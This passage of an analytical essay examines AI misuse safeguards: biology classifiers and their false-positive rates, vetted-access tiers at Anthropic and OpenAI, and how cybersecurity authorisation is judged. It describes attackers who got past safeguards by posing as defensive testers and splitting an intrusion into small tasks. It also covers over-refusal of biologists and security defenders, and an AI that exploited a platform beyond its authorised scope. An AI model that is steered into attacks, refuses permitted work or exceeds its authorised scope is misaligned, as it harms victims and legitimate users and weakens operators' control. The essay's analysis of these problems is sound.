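If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, the second check cuts review time from about 425 hours to under 12. But the 64% figure assumes that the two checks make errors independently. If both wrongly flag the same harmless questions about growing a virus, the second check removes far fewer false flags, as in the last row.

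Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less similar to the classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores were to each other, which is encouraging. However, they measured this on attempted jailbreaks, while the calculation depends on how the checks err on harmless requests. The probe and the classifier also learned from examples based on the same constitution. A biologist who reads the whole conversation, or an investigator who looks at where the account connects from, would be a more independent check.

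Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate already comes from two stages, a probe and a classifier. Out of 10 million requests, the probe would send about 550,000 to the classifier, and the system would refuse about 5,000. A third filter of the same kind would probably help much less than a reader might expect from the table.

The harm done by a wrong flag depends on what happens next. When 98% of flags are wrong, sending 5,000 harmless questions to a slightly weaker model is a nuisance, but closing 5,000 accounts or reporting their owners to the police would be indefensible. Anthropic's policy that a block doesn't necessarily count against the user therefore makes sense.

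### Why this ban suits a classifier

The ban on help with biological weapons mainly concerns a model's outputs, which classifiers can assess better than a user's purpose. Detailed instructions for making a dangerous pathogen easier to spread are harmful mainly because of what they contain. Even if an honest scientist asked for them, they would still be dangerous if someone else later obtained them.

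The ban can also be narrow. When Anthropic first deployed these classifiers in 2025, it intended them to block only "a narrow class" of information about weapons of mass destruction. Very few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous material, and the potential harm is so great that most users would accept some mistaken refusals. The same error rate would be much harder to justify for a rule against rude messages.

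Occasional failures also do less harm than they would under most bans. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, somebody who reworded a question 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. But building a weapon requires many answers, and a long run of blocked attempts gives the people monitoring the account good reason to look more closely.

### Where useful biology is blocked

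The classifiers' scope had widened by June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give an attacker capabilities not available elsewhere. A filter for a weaker model can focus on weapon recipes, but once a model can do much of a skilled researcher's work, its help with ordinary laboratory problems may also be dangerous.

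Blocked users received an answer from Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic could instead have delayed the whole release by weeks or months while it refined the filter. Its choice was reasonable for the many customers who never ask about biology, but nearly all the disruption fell on biologists, who work in a field where Anthropic expects AI to do the most good.

The rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity quickly provoked a backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The complaint was fair, because the launch had promoted the model for drug discovery, yet biologists who paid for the best model got the second best on the questions that had been advertised.

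In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution with advice from internal and outside experts, described the harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The announcement doesn't give the number that remained, or the share of dangerous requests that the new classifier misses. These are the likely results for five requests to Fable 5 since then:

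| Request | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A patient asks what a blood test means | Fable 5 answers |
| A student asks how viruses copy themselves | Fable 5 answers |
| A drug company wants to design a new molecule | Opus 5 answers |
| A vaccine laboratory asks how to grow a weakened virus | Opus 5 answers, unless its own safeguards also block the request |
| Somebody wants to make a pathogen spread more easily | Opus 5 receives the request and should refuse |

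The fourth request shows why a better classifier cannot remove the conflict. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that kept a poisoner from getting help with isolating toxins would also have blocked that project.

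Anthropic deliberately blocks most such dual-use requests, including many in virology, toxicology and molecular design. It also blocks some requests that are very probably harmless but close to the boundary, a practice it calls a safety margin. The company counts a flag as a false positive only when the request is outside the topics the classifier is meant to cover. A blocked request from a virologist developing a vaccine doesn't count if it falls within those topics. The false positive rate can therefore be low even if the classifier often obstructs legitimate research.

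Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research and drug development. The classifiers check uploaded files and search results as well as what the user types, so a lawyer could trigger a block by uploading a toxicology report. Anthropic charges for requests that the biology classifier blocks before any answer appears, to discourage coordinated attacks, but does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. Anthropic says false positives are rarer in biology, but a virologist whose request is wrongly blocked this way still pays for the refusal and then for the weaker model's answer.

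### Harmless questions that add up

A dangerous biology project can also consist entirely of textbook questions spread over several weeks and accounts, much as the Burke Institute's campaign consisted of ordinary requests to ChatGPT.

The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes researchers who hid their location and the purpose of their work. One reportedly used rented American servers and an automatically generated account to reach Claude from a region where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Anthropic cut off access because of the overall pattern.

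The pattern doesn't prove that the researchers were building a weapon. A scientist might hide their location to use a service that is unavailable at home, and military institutions also develop vaccines. Anthropic could justify closing the accounts on the concealment alone, but calling the work bioweapons research would require stronger evidence.

### Exemptions for biologists

Anthropic and OpenAI offer vetted researchers looser filters. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two models are the same underlying system. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

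The benchmark results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* give some idea of what Fable's users lose to its safeguards. On a general test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to the safeguards. The loss is small for scientists in general, but an average over many fields is a poor measure of the loss in virology. On a protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and the cheaper Opus 5.5, without its safeguards, scored 82.6%. A protein designer approved for looser filters on Opus might therefore not need Mythos.

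OpenAI acknowledges that its normal safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. A university with a biosafety office and an OpenAI contract has a good chance of qualifying, but a doctoral student with an equally good project at a small college in Kenya may have no institution that can apply.

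Approved customers also give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, which may worry a drug company with an unpatented molecule. Anthropic is developing a system that would monitor prompts and answers stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Some monitoring is still needed after vetting. The platform in the Tom's Guide report served many researchers, and a supplier that had approved all of it would still have needed to find the few who were hiding their purpose.

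## Cybersecurity work, where attack and defence look alike

Most security work is harmless or criminal depending on whether the computer's owner has permitted it, whereas instructions for making a virus spread more easily are dangerous whoever asks for them. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. A tester looks for a vulnerability, a flaw that lets people do something the software should prevent, and often writes an exploit, code that uses the flaw, to prove the flaw is real. A criminal takes the same steps without permission.

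Even purely defensive work produces material that attackers want. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, found over 400 flaws that could give an intruder greater privileges, all in the core of a popular operating system. Until the developers fix them all, a criminal with the list could use it to choose a flaw to exploit. Fixes also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then attack people who haven't updated.

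A classifier can often recognise that somebody wants an exploit, but the request doesn't reveal whether the user has permission to run it.

### Four requests

Suppose a model receives these four requests about a hospital's computers:

| Request | Verdict | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Check the code of our appointment system and fix any flaws | Allowed | Hardly any, since the result is a repair |
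| Write an exploit for this published flaw so we can see whether our server is vulnerable | Allowed if the user is telling the truth | Whether the user runs the server |
| Scan this hospital's network and try to get in | Forbidden without the hospital's permission | Whether the hospital agreed to this test, on these systems |
| Lock the hospital's patient records and write a ransom note | Forbidden | The purpose, which is in the request |

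Someone who had stolen the appointment system's code could send the first request, but refusing it would also block nearly every programmer who wants safer software. In the second and third requests, a user can change the model's decision with one false sentence. The model can't call the hospital to check, and it can't tell whether the signature on an uploaded letter of permission is genuine.

The hospital can permit an attack on its own servers but not on the company that hosts its email, so a tester who finds a way from one to the other has to stop there. The fourth request resembles a legitimate exercise, since hospitals sometimes rehearse a ransomware attack on copies of their files, but a rehearsal doesn't require locking the real records or demanding money.

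A supplier could check some claims by technical means, such as asking the user to place a code on the website they want to test. This would stop most strangers but not an intruder who already controlled the site, and it would prove control of only that one site.

### How the two policies draw the line

Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* describes a ban on compromising computers and networks that Anthropic added to its usage policy in 2025, while still allowing people to look for vulnerabilities with consent. The relevant section now lists eight prohibited activities. Six are prohibited only if they are unauthorised, such as bypassing a login system "without authorization". The other two, creating malware and denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails), have no such qualifier.

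A paragraph at the end of the section exempts research on systems that users own or have permission to test, or that fall within a bug bounty programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws. The exemption probably also covers a student who looks for flaws in a downloaded web browser without the maker's permission, because the student owns the laptop it runs on.

OpenAI's public policy has a single line on cybersecurity, which forbids the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". Read literally, this covers a hired penetration tester, who breaches another's system, though OpenAI clearly doesn't mean that. Its more precise rule for approved security users forbids using even dual-use methods against a system if they mean harm, lack permission or exceed the permission they have.

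Any one of the three is enough to break the rule. A bank's database administrator who copies customer records to sell them has authorisation but malicious intent. Anthropic's section on computer systems fits that case less well, though its bans on fraud and misuse of private data would cover it. A tester hired to examine a website who then reads the staff's email has exceeded their authorisation.

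Neither company appears to contact the owner of each system before a test. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, last revised in October 2026, requires a company's in-house testers to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An outside testing firm can instead show a recognised accreditation, membership of an international forum of security teams, or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. These credentials show that the applicant is a real security professional, but not that the owner of a particular system has agreed to a test.

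### Attackers who said they were defenders

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small technical tasks, most of which would have looked ordinary in a real test.

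*Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, puts the number of targets at about 30, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

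The false story was convincing enough for the attackers to start the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic then spent about ten days mapping the operation and closing accounts as it found them. The company did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the attackers worked unnoticed.

Anthropic notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and other companies. According to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, the company also updated its detection systems, added classifiers and began developing tools to spot such campaigns earlier. Better detection is a good response to this kind of misuse because, as with the Burke Institute's accounts, the requests are more suspicious together than individually.

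Security researchers criticised Anthropic's report for leaving out the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that would have let other companies check their own networks. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the prompts, which imitators could have copied, but that reason doesn't apply to the addresses. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Others thought the report read like an advertisement for a powerful product.

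The figure of 80 to 90% is also hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counted. If one human instruction set off 500 automatic scans, the software carried out nearly all the steps, but ordinary hacking tools have done that for decades. The figure would mean more if Claude also chose which flaws to exploit. Even if the critics are right to doubt Claude's autonomy, a supplier enforcing its rules still cannot rely on what users say about their own authorisation.

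### Access by identity

OpenAI began offering looser safeguards to verified defenders in February 2026, but its *Trusted Access for Cyber* still forbade them to steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. Anthropic was more restrictive at first. In April it gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for wide release, while OpenAI added higher levels of verification with access to more powerful tools (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026)).

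In June Anthropic introduced the split between Fable, for everyone, and Mythos, for vetted customers. Working with the US government, it first offered Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*. With Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, two people can still ask the same model the same question and get different answers because Anthropic has vetted only one of them.

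OpenAI has two equivalents. Its general model, Astra, refuses less when an approved organisation switches on a special mode, much like the split between Fable and Mythos. OpenAI also trains separate security models. The newest, GPT-6 Cyber, is a version of Astra (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). OpenAI initially limited it to a few approved customers because of the risk of misuse (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*).

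Both companies now sort applicants into levels. OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak.

| Level | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Identity, account security and a description of the work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing; the applicant must also attest to background checks and secure devices |
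| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 users | An in-depth review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work, with looser safeguards on some general models | Organisations and adults applying individually | Identity and trust checks; individuals also need a physical security key |
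| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development, including with security models | Organisations | A separate approval with stronger verification |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes | Daybreak Red organisations | A further approval for this model |

The companies' positions have partly reversed since April. An independent researcher with Defense Access can now use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work. Someone with Daybreak Blue gets looser safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but standard ones on Astra and the 6.2 models, where OpenAI loosens them only for Red organisations. OpenAI had reason to be cautious with Astra, whose release it delayed after finding critical hacking abilities in safety tests (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)).

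### What the companies still watch

Anthropic continues to monitor participants after approving them. It normally keeps their data so that it can look for misuse, and staff can review what automated systems flag. It has mostly kept the programme off Amazon's Bedrock cloud service because Bedrock doesn't yet support that review. In an approval email that one customer posted, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic limits the looser safeguards to the uses described in the application and reserves the right to withdraw them.

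Anthropic bans extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks at every level. The ban on denial-of-service attacks is hard to reconcile with the usage policy's exemption for testing one's own systems. A shop that flooded its own website with traffic before a busy weekend, to see whether it would stay up, could rely on the exemption but might still violate the programme's ban. Describing this as a "load test" is probably safer than calling it an "attack", though the traffic could be identical.

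Many of the checks concern the customer's own security, because anyone who stole an approved account would also get its looser safeguards. Defense Access customers must currently replace the keys that connect their software to Claude at least every seven days, and from 15 December they may not use long-lived keys at all. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so an approved company can give it to the testers and keep standard safeguards for everyone else.

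An honest user's model can also go beyond what the system's owner authorised. In its August announcement, OpenAI mentioned an incident in which AI exploited Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the newer model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Such training addresses a problem that vetting users can't, because a background check on a tester doesn't show whether the software will stay within the client's network.

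### How often defenders meet a refusal

Axios reported in August that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a mild example. Helton asked Claude Code to help find interesting patterns in new configuration options for Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. Helton received an error message that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. Attackers can abuse such scripts, so there was some basis for flagging the request, but it was about understanding a common tool.

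OpenAI has published figures from an internal test of advanced requests, including ones to get round login systems and to chain several exploits together:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the remaining refusals must have come from the model's own training. Approval for Blue would have made almost no difference to a defender whose work requires exploits.

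These figures don't measure how often the models refuse legitimate work. The test contained only advanced requests, so a defender who mostly reviews code would meet far fewer refusals than the first row suggests. A completed request also isn't always a good result. One of OpenAI's published examples is a request for a tool that bypasses the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, which can give whoever holds them access to someone's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied and the other three setups refused. An authorised tester might need that tool, but a thief might want it too, so a score of 95% is good only if the vetting prevented thieves from using the model.

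A more useful study would take requests from real, authorised tests, have independent testers label them, and report how many the supplier blocks at each level of access. It would also report how many requests from known attackers get through, because a supplier can easily reduce refusals by allowing every request.

A model that refuses less is not always better at the work. On one OpenAI test of finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model, which the company attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. A hospital's security team may lose little by staying on a lower access level, while a firm that specialises in exploits could lose a great deal. In a testimonial selected by OpenAI, Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, says GPT-5.6-Cyber finished work in under a day that earlier models had not resolved after weeks. His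 account gives some idea of what a competitor denied access would be missing.

### Who gets left out

Anthropic has a separate route to Red Team Access for small testing firms without a recognised accreditation. They need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A firm registered less than a year ago can't qualify this way, however skilled its testers are. A consultant who works alone and applies as an individual can get only Defense Access, which covers confirming a flaw but not developing exploits. But bug bounty programmes often require a working exploit before they pay.

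A testing firm needs further approval to use Claude on behalf of clients. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but is currently taking longer, and approval for client services takes about another week. These waits are tolerable for planned work but too long for a company that has just discovered an intruder, unless it applied in advance.

Money is another barrier. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* argues that needing both approval and "a hefty wallet" has widened the gap between the haves and have-nots in cybersecurity. OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits to teams doing defensive security work, which helps with the price but doesn't remove the need for approval. Small hospitals and utilities may benefit more from the approach in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, which is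 to build the model into security products they already use. Under Anthropic's current rules, customers of these products can't direct the model or see its raw output, so Anthropic has less reason to vet each of them.

Foreign researchers face different obstacles. Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards from any individual applicant it serves, but its usage policy bars access from unsupported regions, whatever the applicant's credentials. Applying for the top level is awkward even for organisations in friendly countries. If Brazil's grid operator wanted Claude to attack a copy of its control system, it would have to tell Anthropic, an American company that reviews applications with the US government, what it wanted to test. Some operators will reasonably decide not to share their weaknesses with the US government and will use a less capable model instead.

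With this vetting in place, the attackers in the 2025 campaign would have needed more than a false sentence in a prompt to get the looser safeguards. But a state intelligence service can register a real company, hire certified testers and wait a year. Vetting works better against ordinary criminals, who have less time and money and more to fear from giving their names. A supplier therefore still needs to monitor approved customers, even though an approved tester's normal work looks much like an attack.

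Defenders also depend on decisions they can't control. In June, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after launching them and later restored it, according to a notice on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw a customer's place in the verification programme at its "sole discretion". A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days, but the same company decides again. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This criterion has little to do with honesty and probably favours well-known firms. If the companies published how many applicants they reject, by country and size of firm, outsiders could at least see whether the vetting excludes suspicious applicants or just small and foreign ones.
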